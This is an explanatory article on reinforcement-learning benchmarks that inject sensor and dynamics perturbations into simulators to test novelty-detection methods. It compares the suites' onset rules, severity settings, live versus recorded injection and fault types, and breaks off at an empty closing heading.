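# Benchmarks that inject perturbations to test novelty detection in reinforcement learning

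## What the benchmarks test and how a test episode runs

Novelty detection in reinforcement learning means noticing that a trained agent's situation differs from the one it was trained in. Benchmarks for this task start with an agent that performs well in a simulator, deliberately change something in the simulator (such as a sensor reading, the strength of gravity, or the image on the screen), and measure whether a detector running alongside the agent detects the change. Because the experimenters know exactly when the change began, they can grade the detector at each step. This is much harder with failures that arise on their own, since often nobody knows when the failure began.

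### The agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The standard small example is CartPole, in which a pole is hinged to a cart and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright.

At each time step the agent receives an *observation*, which in CartPole is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *policy*, usually a neural network, turns the observation into an *action*, in this case a push to the left or right. The simulator then computes what happens next according to the environment's *dynamics*, which in CartPole depend on a few constants. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) lists the defaults: gravity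 of 9.8, a cart of mass 1.0, a pole of mass 0.1 and length 0.5, and a push of force 10.

An *episode* is one run, from the start until the pole falls or time runs out, and a *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of its observations, actions and rewards. Each step with the pole up earns one point, and an episode lasts at most 500 steps, so a perfect score is 500. The policy trained in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) averages 500.

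The usual formal description is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The transition function represents the dynamics, and later definitions rely on it.

Nothing in this setup signals a problem. The policy network computes an action from any four numbers, including combinations that never came up in training, and the output is always push left or push right. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, report that in situations unlike their training, learned policies tend to produce unpredictable outputs with no sign of uncertainty about the input. Policies can keep issuing actions while their performance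 drops. When Danesh and Fern altered gravity partway through CartPole episodes, the same policy's average score fell from 500 to about 405. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, altered engine power lowered the average from 213.5 to 81.

A falling reward would itself be a warning, but Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that computing the reward after deployment is often infeasible, for example because it would take human supervision or an external monitoring system. They therefore leave reward monitoring out of the problem.

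Detectors built for image classifiers do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning either. A classifier's output does not affect its next image, but an agent's actions help determine its next observation, so a small change can grow. In an example from Müller and colleagues, an agent drives over a shelf because the shelf's position has changed, and products fall off, block the way and damage the agent. A detector has to deal with both the original change and any further changes caused by the agent's reaction.

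### One test episode

In CartPole, Danesh and Fern train a policy in the nominal (unaltered) environment and then freeze it. If the policy kept learning, it would adapt to the perturbation and keep changing the data the detector receives. Later suites share much of this procedure. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), for example, uses a single frozen LunarLander policy for every run, nominal or perturbed.

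Next, the researchers run the frozen policy in the nominal environment and store the trajectories. Danesh and Fern store 10,000 per task, while Mittag and colleagues fit their detectors on 30. These trajectories are the detector's only standard of normality, and they cover only one policy's behavior, which is much less than the nominal environment permits. If another competent policy let the cart move near the end of its track, a detector might well score those steps as unusual even though the physics had not changed.

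The experimenters then fit the detector. Haider and colleagues use one part of the stored data to train a model of the dynamics and the rest to set the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Neither part contains a perturbed step. This matches how Müller and colleagues see conditions outside the laboratory, where normal data are easy to collect but abnormal data are scarce and never exhaustive, so nobody can train a detector on labelled examples of everything that might go wrong.

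Each test episode starts in the nominal environment. At a randomly chosen step, called the onset, the simulator switches to an altered version, in which gravity might take a value between 9 and 11, or one sensor might read zero. The change remains until the episode ends, and the policy keeps acting on the observations it receives. Danesh and Fern produce 1,000 such episodes for each pairing of task and perturbation.

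Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps and the onset falls at step 200. Steps before 200 carry the label "nominal" and steps from 200 onward the label "perturbed". The detector receives the trajectory without the labels and gives every step an anomaly score; with a threshold, the scores become alarms. The experimenters then compare the detector's output with the labels:

- They check whether perturbed steps tend to score higher than nominal ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed step outscores a randomly chosen nominal step, with 0.5 as chance.
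- They count the steps from the onset to the first alarm after it (the detection delay).
- They count how often the detector raised an alarm when nothing was wrong (the false-alarm rate).

The label marks a step as perturbed whenever the perturbation is switched on, even if the simulator responds normally on that step. For example, one perturbation in *OOD-RL-Bench* enlarges the lander's movements only on steps when the policy commands the main engine, but every step after the onset counts as perturbed. A detector that flagged only the abnormal responses would therefore lose points for not flagging the normal steps between them.

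Haider and colleagues repeat the test with many random perturbation onsets and starting states, because both can affect how the episode unfolds. On average, this yields as many perturbed steps as nominal ones. Mittag and colleagues instead fix the onset at step 166 of 500. Perturbed steps then always come late in the episode, so a score that only rises because the lander is descending would look like successful detection. To correct for this, they use matched-time AUROC, which compares perturbed steps only with clean steps at the same positions in an episode.

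### Sensor perturbations and dynamics perturbations

The main distinction among perturbations is where the change enters. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) defines this distinction in terms of the Markov decision process. A sensor perturbation ("sensory anomaly" in the paper) changes the agent's observations but not the underlying dynamics. A dynamics perturbation ("semantic anomaly") changes the transition function P(s′ | s, a), so the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. Danesh and Fern had earlier made much the same distinction between "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected" anomalies.

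In CartPole, a velocity reading stuck at zero is a sensor perturbation and a heavier pole is a dynamics perturbation. The stuck reading does not change the physics, but it can change where the cart goes, because the policy pushes the cart differently in response to the false reading. It also hides part of the state, which, as Nasvytis and colleagues note, makes the process *partially observable*. The two types of perturbation are distinguished by their cause, and their visible effects can overlap a good deal. A real event can also produce both types at once. In a hailstorm, one of the examples Nasvytis and colleagues give, ice obscures a self-driving car's cameras and makes the road slippery.

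*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes between two cases. In the first, the environment's transition function differs from the one in training. In the second, the environment is unchanged, but the agent reaches a state it rarely met in training. Benchmarks that inject perturbations do not test for the second case. If a lander in an unaltered simulator tumbles into a position it never visited in training, the benchmark labels the step nominal and counts an alarm there as false.

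Researchers use different terms for this task. Müller and colleagues write of "anomaly detection", Danesh and Fern of "out-of-distribution dynamics detection", and *A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection in World Models* (2023) uses "novelty detection". Haider and colleagues observe that researchers use these terms and "outlier detection" interchangeably, and propose keeping "out-of-distribution" for changes to the dynamics. Nasvytis and colleagues object that this leaves no name for detecting sensor faults, which much of the earlier work had studied, and suggest "generalized out-of-distribution detection" to cover both. For most purposes these terms mean the same thing, though the perturbations each author has in mind can differ.

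### The detectors and the suites

Most of the detectors in these benchmarks belong to one of four families:

- Policy-uncertainty detectors score how unsure the agent's own network is, for instance by how far several separately trained copies of it disagree.
- Prediction-error detectors learn to predict the next observation and score the gap between the prediction and what arrives.
- Time-series detectors summarise the last several steps in statistics such as averages and autocorrelations, and score how unusual the summary is.
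- Density and distance detectors score how rare an observation would be among the nominal ones, or how far it lies from them.

According to Nasvytis and colleagues, Sedlmeier and colleagues developed the first practical detection method for reinforcement learning in 2019 and tested it on a grid world with a changed layout and on LunarLander with the landing platform moved. There was no shared test then, so people who built detectors also had to build their own environments.

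Two suites published in 2021 have nearly opposite designs. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro alter the environment from the first step, so there is no onset to detect, and they evaluate detectors on the altered versions in which the trained policy fails. Danesh and Fern introduce the change mid-episode and avoid perturbations that make the agent crash soon afterwards, because a crash is trivial to detect and a detector is meant to give warning before one. AUROC on Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's suite therefore measures how well a detector distinguishes an altered environment from the original, not how quickly it would react to a change.

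Müller and colleagues argued in 2022 that most existing tests were ordinary pattern-recognition problems for which reinforcement learning only supplied the data. They also argued that faults such as Gaussian noise or a dead sensor are so easy to anticipate that developers could train the policy to withstand them. They wanted tests to use subtler changes that arise from the task and develop over time.

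Part of that criticism seems to rest on an incomplete description of Danesh and Fern's suite. Müller and colleagues, and later Haider and colleagues, say it contains only sensor noise, but the paper specifies eight perturbations, four of them to the dynamics. The confusion may come from the code repository, *Anomalous RL Environments*, whose description lists only the four sensor faults. Later results reported "on Danesh and Fern's benchmark" may therefore omit the dynamics perturbations.

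Haider, a co-author of the 2022 critique, followed it with a suite devoted to changed dynamics in robot-control tasks. Nasvytis and colleagues then addressed a different weakness, which was that earlier suites mostly added noise that was independent from one step to the next. Dust on a camera lens, by contrast, produces the same systematic error repeatedly. In their tests, the policy trains with independent noise already present. When the perturbation begins, the noise becomes correlated over time but its strength stays the same, so a detector that responds only to the sudden appearance of noise would miss the change.

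*OOD-RL-Bench*, from July 2026, contributes a common protocol in which eight detectors read the same trajectory records for nine perturbations. It does not claim to be the first suite of its kind. Its published results so far come from one task and one trained policy.

| Suite | Tasks | Simulator | Perturbations | Onset rule | Scores reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021 | CartPole, Pendulum, Pong | OpenAI Gym | Changed gravity, masses, lengths, forces and limits on speed and torque; corrupted Pong images | Altered from the first step | AUROC |
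| Danesh and Fern, 2021 | Acrobot, CartPole, LunarLander; Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2D | OpenAI Gym for the first three; PyBullet for the other four | Four sensor faults; wind from either side, changed gravity, changed body parts or motor power | Random step, lasting to the end | AUROC, detection delay, false-alarm rate per nominal step |
| Haider and colleagues, 2023 | CartPole, HalfCheetah, Reacher, Pusher | MuJoCo | Scaled, offset or noisy actions; changed body masses; an external force | Random step, lasting to the end | AUROC, F1 (a combination of precision and recall) |
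| Nasvytis and colleagues, 2024 | CartPole, Acrobot, Reacher, and a bare noise signal with no task | OpenAI Gym | Noise that becomes correlated over time, in observations or in states | Random step at least five steps from either end, lasting to the end | AUROC, detection time |
| Mittag and colleagues, 2026 | LunarLander | Gymnasium | Five changes to recorded observations; four live faults in actions or dynamics | Fixed at step 166 of 500 | Matched-time AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve and false-positive rate; detection delay |

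Two of the suites in the table include HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, but a detector's scores on the two versions are not comparable. Danesh and Fern simulate the robot in PyBullet, while Haider and colleagues use MuJoCo and different perturbations.

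## Applying a perturbation: live or recorded, and how strong

An experimenter can give a simulated agent a faulty angle sensor in two ways. With live injection, the experimenter corrupts the readings while the agent acts, so the agent responds to them. With recorded injection, the agent finishes an undisturbed run before the experimenter alters the angle readings in the stored log. The detector receives a log in both cases, but only the live log includes the agent's responses to the fault. The amount of evidence also depends on the size of the change, which each suite sets by its own rule.

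### The same noise, live and recorded

Live injection happens inside the simulator's loop. On each step after the onset:

1. The simulator produces an observation from the true state.
2. If the sensor is faulty, the injector alters the observation before the policy receives it.
3. The policy picks an action based on what it received.
4. If the actuator is faulty, the injector substitutes another action. If the physics has changed, it alters the rule for the next state.
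5. The simulator computes the next state, and the loop continues from there.

Danesh and Fern inject all eight of their perturbations this way. The pseudocode from Nasvytis and colleagues illustrates that the order of operations matters. Noise added after the simulator updates the state changes only the agent's observation. If the injector adds the same noise before the update, the physics continues from the noisy state, which makes the noise a dynamics perturbation.

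In recorded injection, the experimenter first runs the policy to the end without a perturbation, then picks a step where the perturbation should start. The experimenter overwrites the stored observations from that step on and leaves the stored actions unchanged.

Suppose the pole leans 0.01 radians to the right at step 200 of a CartPole episode, and the noise subtracts 0.03, so the reading shows a lean of 0.02 radians to the left. To keep the pole upright, a policy generally pushes the cart in the direction of the lean.

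In the live version, the policy therefore pushes the cart left, which makes the pole lean further right. Step 201 starts from this worse position, and the next reading is the new angle plus fresh noise. Fifty steps later, the cart may be far from where it would have been without the noise.

In the recorded version, the policy received the correct angle and pushed right, and the pole came back up. The experimenter changed the recorded value from 0.01 to −0.02 only afterwards, so the true state at step 201 was the same as in the clean run.

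A prediction-error detector could detect the noise in both logs, because a noisy reading is a poor basis for predicting the next one. Only the live log also contains the cart's wandering, which a density detector might flag even if the noise were too small to stand out. The recorded log, unlike the live one, pairs a reading of "leaning left" with a push to the right, which this policy would not have chosen. A detector that scores observations and actions together could detect that mismatch, although a real sensor fault would not produce it.

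### Which faults can be added afterwards

*OOD-RL-Bench* uses both methods. Five of its nine perturbations are recorded: random noise, readings that drop to zero, values shuffled in time, a sudden shift in all the readings, and delayed observations. The other four are live: a stuck actuator, movements scaled by a constant, the same scaling only when the main engine fires, and scaling that ramps up gradually.

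Mittag and colleagues consider recorded injection faithful when the fault only changes the observation stream, but they require live injection when it changes how the policy and the environment interact. A stuck actuator, for example, requires live injection. Replacing every action in a clean log with "left engine" from the onset on would not change the lander's recorded path, which resulted from the engines that actually fired. In the live version, the held action drives the lander and changes its path. A density detector scored best on this fault, which Mittag and colleagues attribute to the unusual states the lander reached.

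Recorded injection has the practical advantage that each perturbed log has a clean copy, identical except for the injected change, so any difference in anomaly scores must come from the injection. For a live fault, the comparison is a separate run with the same random seed and no fault. The two runs can diverge after the fault begins, in which case the detector's result reflects both the fault and its consequences.

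Mittag and colleagues also argue that recorded injection gives every detector the same trajectory, so differences in control cannot affect the comparison. This reason seems weaker, because their detectors score finished logs in both live and recorded modes, so an alarm cannot change a run.

One of the five, shuffling values in time, could not be applied live because it can move a reading from step 400 to step 200, before the simulator has computed it.

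Recorded noise accurately simulates a broken sensor only when the detector has its own data line and that line corrupts the readings while the policy still receives good ones. If the policy reads the same broken sensor, recorded injection leaves out the policy's reaction, which can be large. In Danesh and Fern's live tests on LunarLander, random sensor noise lowered the average return (the total reward of an episode) from 213.5 to 185.8, and sensors stuck at zero lowered it to 124.4. The agent with stuck sensors lost 42% of its return, so it presumably flew quite differently, and a recorded test would miss that change because the flight is recorded before the fault is added.

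For random noise, the omission probably makes little difference to the best score on *OOD-RL-Bench*, because a detector already reaches an AUROC of 0.999 from the noise alone.

A live observation delay may be easier to detect than the benchmark's score for recorded delay suggests, at least when it affects the policy too. The recorded readings are genuine earlier states of the lander, so each one looks normal by itself, and the best detector reaches only 0.697. With a live delay, the policy would steer by a position up to ten steps old. Controllers that act on stale information tend to overcorrect, so the lander might begin to swing from side to side, which would soon take it into states that a density detector could flag. The benchmark has no live delay to test this.

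### How each suite chooses the strength

A very weak perturbation may have no effect on the agent, and a very strong one can crash it within a few steps. The suites test different parts of the range between these extremes.

To rule out perturbations that soon crash the agent, Danesh and Fern set the strength for each task in pilot tests and let sensor faults affect at most 20% of the observation's features. They pick a new random subset of features for each episode. CartPole cannot meet this limit because it has only four features, so a fault in one affects 25%. They report the return under each perturbation, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The table gives four of their seven tasks. Ant is a simulated walking robot with four legs, and Hopper is one with a single leg.

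| Condition | CartPole | LunarLander | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 500 | 213.5 | 3297.2 | 2678.0 |
| Random sensor noise | 448.3 | 185.8 | 2172.3 | 1928.4 |
| Sensor miscalibration | 423.8 | 148.3 | 2190.3 | 1951.3 |
| Sensor drift | 438.0 | 129.3 | 2185.5 | 1777.3 |
| Sensor stuck at zero | 429.1 | 124.4 | 2195.0 | 1928.8 |
| Wind, left to right | 408.7 | 117.1 | 2022.8 | 1538.3 |
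| Wind, right to left | 409.3 | 117.8 | 2006.9 | 1546.4 |
| Changed gravity | 405.4 | 100.5 | 1955.1 | 1474.3 |
| Changed body parts or motor power | 411.7 | 81.0 | 2051.3 | 1597.2 |

Danesh and Fern describe these losses as not catastrophic, which fits CartPole better than the other tasks. Changed gravity reduces the CartPole agent's return by 19% and the Ant agent's by 41%, even though Ant's gravity rises by at most 7%. The losses after the onset may be larger than the table shows, because its averages may include the normal steps before a random onset. If they do, and the onset falls halfway through the episode on average, a 41% loss over the whole episode means that the Ant agent loses roughly 80% of its reward once gravity has changed.

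These are averages over changes of very different sizes. For example, CartPole's gravity can take any value from 9 to 11, which includes the normal 9.8, so some episodes are labeled "perturbed" when almost nothing has changed.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro do nearly the opposite and keep the versions in which the agent fails. They choose from a grid in which each CartPole constant ranges from a tenth of its default to ten times it. The detectors' reported results are not all for the same versions. Among the changes to gravity, one detector scores highest when gravity is set to 49, another at 78.4 and a third at 98, so even within this suite a difference in scores can partly reflect a difference in perturbation strength.

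Haider and colleagues define two levels of perturbation by their expected effects. A minor perturbation should not affect the policy's performance, and they do not expect an alarm. A severe one should reduce performance, and the detector should raise an alarm. Their minor perturbations fit this definition, since they reduced the reward on average by 0% in CartPole and HalfCheetah and by 1% in Pusher and Reacher, two robot-arm tasks. By this definition, a detector can also be too sensitive, because an alarm about a harmless change would waste someone's time. The other suites mostly give credit for detecting any change, harmless or not.

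For their correlated-noise tests, Nasvytis and colleagues define light, medium and strong noise as the amounts that reduce the return by about 1%, 25% and 50%. To measure the reduction, they train a new agent under each amount of uncorrelated noise until its reward stabilises, average its reward over 50 episodes, and compare that average with the reward of an agent trained and run without noise. The percentages therefore measure the loss that remains after the agent has adapted to the noise. An agent trained without noise would probably lose more of its return under the same amount of noise.

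The percentages also do not measure how much the onset reduces return, where the only change is in the noise's correlation over time.

Keeping the strength constant while adding correlation takes some care. In the correlated version, each noise value is a multiple φ of the previous value plus a fresh random term:

Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t

With φ = 0.95, the value the paper uses to illustrate the noise, the variance of Y eventually grows to 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about ten, times the variance of ε. To keep the overall noise equally strong, the experimenter must reduce the standard deviation of ε to about 31% of its earlier value. Nasvytis and colleagues state that the magnitude stays constant, but their formulas include no such rescaling. Without it, a detector could succeed by responding to the increase in noise.

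Their rule failed in one task, Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link arm. Adding noise to the arm's state tended to increase the reward, possibly because random jolts help the arm to swing. No noise strength could therefore count as reducing the reward by 25%, so they left Acrobot out of their tests of state noise.

*OOD-RL-Bench* gives each perturbation a severity σ between 0 and 1, which a separate formula for each type converts into a physical amount without reference to reward. Random noise has a standard deviation of σ times the reading's normal standard deviation. Scaled dynamics multiply every movement by 1 + 1.5σ, and a delay lasts 10σ steps, rounded up. At a severity of 0.5, noise is half as large as a reading's usual variation, movements are 1.75 times their normal size, or readings are five steps old. The formulas do not ensure that the three are equally harmful or equally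 hard to detect at the same severity, so a ranking of faults by difficulty depends partly on the formulas.

### What severity does to a score

Mittag and colleagues measured the effect of severity for one combination, scaled dynamics with a prediction-error detector, using 20 episodes at each severity level. The last column shows the share of clean steps that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the perturbed steps.

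| Severity | Movements multiplied by | Matched-time AUROC | Clean steps with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 69.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 56.4% |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 39.7% |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 28.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 17.0% |

The rise occurs because the detector relies on prediction error, which grows with severity. If the lander would normally move by Δs in one step, a perfect model predicts Δs, but at severity σ the lander moves by (1 + 1.5σ)Δs. The prediction error is then 1.5σΔs, which for the same Δs is eight times as large at severity 0.8 as at 0.1. A real model also makes errors on clean steps, and when σ is small, the errors on perturbed steps are not much larger. When the lander is barely moving, Δs is close to zero, so there is little to detect at any severity.

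The detector is the same in every row, yet its AUROC rises from slightly better than chance to what most readers would call good. Mittag and colleagues report the last row's figure, 0.927, for scaled dynamics in their main results. If they had used severity 0.2 as the standard, they would have reported 0.714 for the same detector.

Other detectors need not follow this curve. When Nasvytis and colleagues ran two detectors on Haider and colleagues' CartPole task with scaled actions, the prediction-error detector went from 0.59 on the minor version to 0.94 on the severe one, while their own time-series detector went from 0.76 down to 0.64. The choice of severity therefore determined which detector came out ahead. (They report AUROC or 1 − AUROC, whichever is higher, so the 0.76 could also mean that perturbed steps tended to score *lower* than nominal ones.)

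Stronger perturbations are not always easier to detect. In the Pong tests by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, the best score of an ensemble detector rose from 0.647 to 0.831 as random image noise increased from level three to level five, but fell from 0.910 to 0.841 as motion blur increased over the same levels.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the benchmark to six environments and met the same problem. The effect of a given severity depended on the environment, and raising the severity sometimes did not steadily increase the effect. Experimenters who choose severities after seeing detector scores can unintentionally pick levels that suit their own detector. Mittag and colleagues therefore set the levels from the environments alone, before looking at any detector's results.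 Only four kinds of perturbation qualified in all six environments.

No such rule applies across suites, and their scores are not comparable, even when the task and the fault have the same name. In Danesh and Fern's suite, "changed gravity in CartPole" means a value between 9 and 11. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's grid uses only values of 4.9 and below or 19.6 and above, so the two ranges do not overlap. If one detector scored 0.9 on Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's suite and another scored 0.7 on Danesh and Fern's, the gap would be smaller than the one severity alone produced in the sweep above.

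Lost return puts different perturbations on a common scale of severity, but it does not predict how easy they are to detect. In Danesh and Fern's Ant task, dynamics perturbations reduced return more than sensor perturbations did (39% against 34% on average), yet the detectors' average AUROC was much lower for dynamics perturbations (0.77 against 0.96). Lost return also cannot be measured for recorded injection, because the agent has collected its reward before the experimenter changes anything.

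## Sensor noise, frozen readings and other observation faults

In many control tasks the observation is a short list of numbers, and most sensor faults in the benchmarks are one-line changes to some of those numbers. In the table below, x_t is the value a working sensor would report at step t, T is the step at which the fault begins, and σ is the severity setting of *OOD-RL-Bench*.

| Fault | Reading at step t, from the onset on | Parameters | Suite |
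|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | x_t + ε_t, with a new Gaussian value ε_t at each step | Mean and standard deviation: (2, 2) in Acrobot; (1, 2) in CartPole; (0, 1) in LunarLander, Ant and Hopper; (0, 0.12) in HalfCheetah and Walker2D | Danesh and Fern |
| Independent noise | x_t + ε_t | Mean 0; standard deviation σ times the reading's own | Mittag and colleagues |
| Clamp to zero | 0 | None | Danesh and Fern |
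| Freeze | x_{T−1}, the last good value | None | None of the five |
| Random dropout | 0 with probability p, otherwise x_t | p = 0.8σ | Mittag and colleagues |
| Wrong calibration | c · x_t | c = 10 in Acrobot; 3 in CartPole and LunarLander; 2 in Ant; 1.25 in the other three | Danesh and Fern |
| Delay | x_{t−k} | k = 10σ, rounded up | Mittag and colleagues |
| Shuffle across time | The value from another step after the onset, chosen by a random reordering | Affects a share σ of the eight readings | Mittag and colleagues |
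| Sudden shift | x_t moved by 2σ standard deviations, with its variance multiplied by 1 + 2σ | Affects all readings | Mittag and colleagues |

Danesh and Fern's remaining sensor fault is drift, in which a small amount of noise grows as the episode continues.

### Values that a working sensor would not report

A simple range check would catch some of these faults without any knowledge of the task. Four of Acrobot's six readings are sines and cosines of the arm's joint angles, so they always lie between −1 and 1. Danesh and Fern's calibration fault multiplies a reading by ten, and their noise adds 2 on average. Both faults often push a sine or cosine outside that range.

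The lander in *OOD-RL-Bench* has a similar weak point. Two of its eight readings are flags that equal 1 when a leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. Mittag and colleagues add noise to all eight, so a flag can have a value like 0.13, which never happens in a nominal run.

CartPole's noise has a mean of 1, so it adds a constant offset as well as random scatter. It is also very large for some sensors. An episode ends when the pole leans by about 0.21 radians, but the noise has a standard deviation of 2. If Danesh and Fern add the noise in the simulator's own units, a noisy angle reading contains almost no information about the pole.

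Dropout at severity 0.5 gives each reading a 40% chance of dropping to zero at each step. The two contact flags are already zero in flight, so dropout can change only the other six readings, and at least one of them drops on about 95% of steps. A height that reads 0.8, then 0, then 0.8 again produces two large errors in a prediction-error detector, one when the reading drops and one when it returns.

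A sudden shift at severity 0.5 moves all eight sensor readings at once, each by one standard deviation. That change is well within the normal range for a single sensor, but the combination is rare in nominal flight.

A wrong calibration factor can be much harder to detect. In HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D the factor is 1.25, so many faulty readings stay within their normal range, and a reading of zero does not change. The best evidence of the fault is disagreement between sensors. Suppose a faulty CartPole sensor reports three times the cart's true velocity. The cart moves at 0.2 and covers 0.004 in one time step of 0.02 seconds, but the sensor reports 0.6, which implies a movement of 0.012. A model that predicts the next position from the reported velocity is off by 0.008. When the cart stands still, the prediction is correct and the fault cannot be detected.

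### Clamped and frozen sensors

"Stuck sensor" can mean a sensor that reports zero or one that keeps reporting its last good value. The benchmarks test only the zero version. According to the description of Danesh and Fern's code, *Anomalous RL Environments*, a sensor that shuts down reads zero from the onset to the end of the run. Dropout in *OOD-RL-Bench* also produces zeros, but the reading can recover at the next step. That suite's "stuck actuator" repeats an action and does not alter the readings.

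None of the five suites freezes a sensor in a task with numerical observations.

The two faults leave different evidence. Suppose a lander's height reads 0.80 and falls by 0.01 per step:

- If the sensor clamps to zero, the reading drops from 0.80 to 0 in one step. After that the lander appears to be at ground level while its contact flags report no contact, a combination that a density detector could flag.
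- If the sensor freezes, the reading stays at 0.80. There is no jump, and 0.80 was the correct height a moment ago. A model that predicts one step ahead expects 0.79 and is off by 0.01.

The one-step prediction error for a frozen sensor does not grow. After 30 steps the true height is 0.50, so the reading is wrong by 0.30. But each new prediction starts from the frozen value, so it is 0.79 again and differs from the reading by only 0.01. A model that predicts 20 steps ahead would be off by 0.20. Danesh and Fern test prediction horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps, so their suite already includes detectors that might work for a frozen sensor, but it does not include that fault.

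A time-series detector could instead look for a reading that has stopped varying, but this works only for readings that normally vary. In Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target, the target's position is fixed during an episode, so freezing that reading would change nothing.

A reading clamped to zero can also be hard to notice if it is normally close to zero, as CartPole's velocities are. In *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore (2026) trained CartPole agents with both velocities set to zero from the start. Agents that received only the current observation averaged 43 points out of 500. Agents that also received the two previous observations scored 500, because the change in position between steps reveals the velocity. A detector can likewise identify a sensor fault when the position changes while the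 velocity reads zero.

Mysore also measured how much the two earlier observations help to predict the next one. With the velocities hidden, the earlier observations reduced the prediction error by 42% under a trained policy but by only 0.2% under a random one. The evidence a sensor fault leaves can therefore depend heavily on the policy. Mysore suggests that a trained policy keeps the cart in a narrow range of states where the missing velocity matters more.

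### Correct values at the wrong time

Delayed readings are genuine, and they follow one another exactly as they did in the clean flight, except at the onset of the delay. With a delay of five steps, the log jumps back once at that point, from the reading for step T−1 to the one for step T−5.

The remaining evidence of the fault is in the actions. After the onset, the log pairs the state from step t−5 with the action from step t, but the action at step t−5 caused the lander's next movement. If the policy fired the main engine at both steps, the logged action happens to match and the transition looks normal. A prediction-error detector gets evidence only when the two actions differ, which may explain the low scores for this fault.

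Shuffling also uses only genuine values, but it is among the easiest faults to detect, with a best AUROC of 0.999. It doesn't change the mean or variance of the readings over the post-onset period, but it randomizes their order. The lander's height might read 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 on successive steps, whereas its actual height changes gradually.

Mittag and colleagues intend the shuffle to imitate cross-talk between sensors or a software error that assigns readings to the wrong signals. A real mix-up would more likely swap two signals, such as height and horizontal position. Each signal would still change smoothly, so the swap would probably be harder to detect than the shuffle.

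### Temporally correlated noise

Nasvytis and colleagues give a smudged camera lens and a malfunctioning robot joint as possible sources of temporally correlated errors. Each error may be too small for a detector that checks one transition at a time to catch, but over a long period the errors could strain or damage the robot. An attacker could also choose perturbations that are correlated over time.

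To produce such noise, they use an autoregressive model, in which each value depends on earlier ones:

Y_t = μ + φ₁Y_{t−1} + φ₂Y_{t−2} + … + φ_pY_{t−p} + ε_t

Here μ is a constant, the coefficients φ set how much of each earlier value carries over, and ε_t is a new random input. They use three versions:

- Uncorrelated noise: Y_t = ε_t
- One-step correlation: Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t
- Two-step correlation: Y_t = φY_{t−2} + ε_t

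With two-step correlation, the even steps form one series and the odd steps form another, independent series. Neighbouring values are therefore uncorrelated, as in ordinary noise. If the two kinds of noise are equally strong, a detector that compares each noise value only with the next cannot distinguish them.

The noise appears in three kinds of environment. In ARTS (Autoregressive Time Series), the observation is a single number that is pure noise. The agent's actions have no effect and there is no reward, so ARTS tests only whether a detector responds to correlation in the noise. ARNO (Autoregressive Noised Observation) adds a separate noise series to each sensor reading, while ARNS (Autoregressive Noised State) adds the noise to the state itself and so alters the dynamics.

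In all three, only the correlation of the noise changes at the onset, which isolates the effect of correlation but does not closely match a smudged lens. A smudge adds an error to the camera's usual noise, whereas ARNO replaces the usual noise with correlated noise. A smudge also tends to cause the same kind of error until someone cleans the lens, but noise with one-step correlation and φ = 0.95 changes sign about once every ten steps. A constant offset would be closer to a smudge. Nasvytis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test noise correlated across readings, although a smudge would affect neighbouring parts of an image together.

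### Does the noise stay equally strong?

The test isolates correlation only if the noise has the same overall strength before and after the onset. In one-step noise, ε_t is independent of the previous value, so the variances add:

Var(Y) = φ² Var(Y) + Var(ε), and therefore Var(Y) = Var(ε) / (1 − φ²)

For φ = 0.95, this is a factor of 10.3, the roughly tenfold increase described earlier, and most of the increase comes quickly. If the correlated series starts from a value drawn from the original noise, its variance is 1.9 times the original after one step, 4.7 times after five steps and 9.1 times after twenty. The variance of two-step noise eventually grows by the same factor.

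Nasvytis and colleagues generated the noise with statsmodels, a Python statistics library. Its standard function for such series sets the size of ε, not of Y, so it would not have kept the noise strength constant by itself.

The results suggest that the noise variance did not grow tenfold. In ARTS, a model trained on uncorrelated noise can do no better than predict the average, so its error is the size of the noise. If the variance had risen by a factor of 10.3, a perturbed step would have had a larger error than a nominal one about 80% of the time, giving an AUROC of roughly 0.8. The prediction-error detector scored 0.51 on one-step noise and 0.50 on two-step noise. It compares each observation with randomly sampled predictions instead of the average, which would shrink the difference in error but probably not remove it.

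The same detector's results on Reacher in ARNO also fit this interpretation. It scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on one-step noise but only 0.50 or 0.51 on two-step noise. Without rescaling, both kinds of noise would have become equally strong, and the detector should have responded to both. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore either rescaled ε or used a coefficient well below the 0.95 in their illustration.

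### How correlated noise becomes detectable

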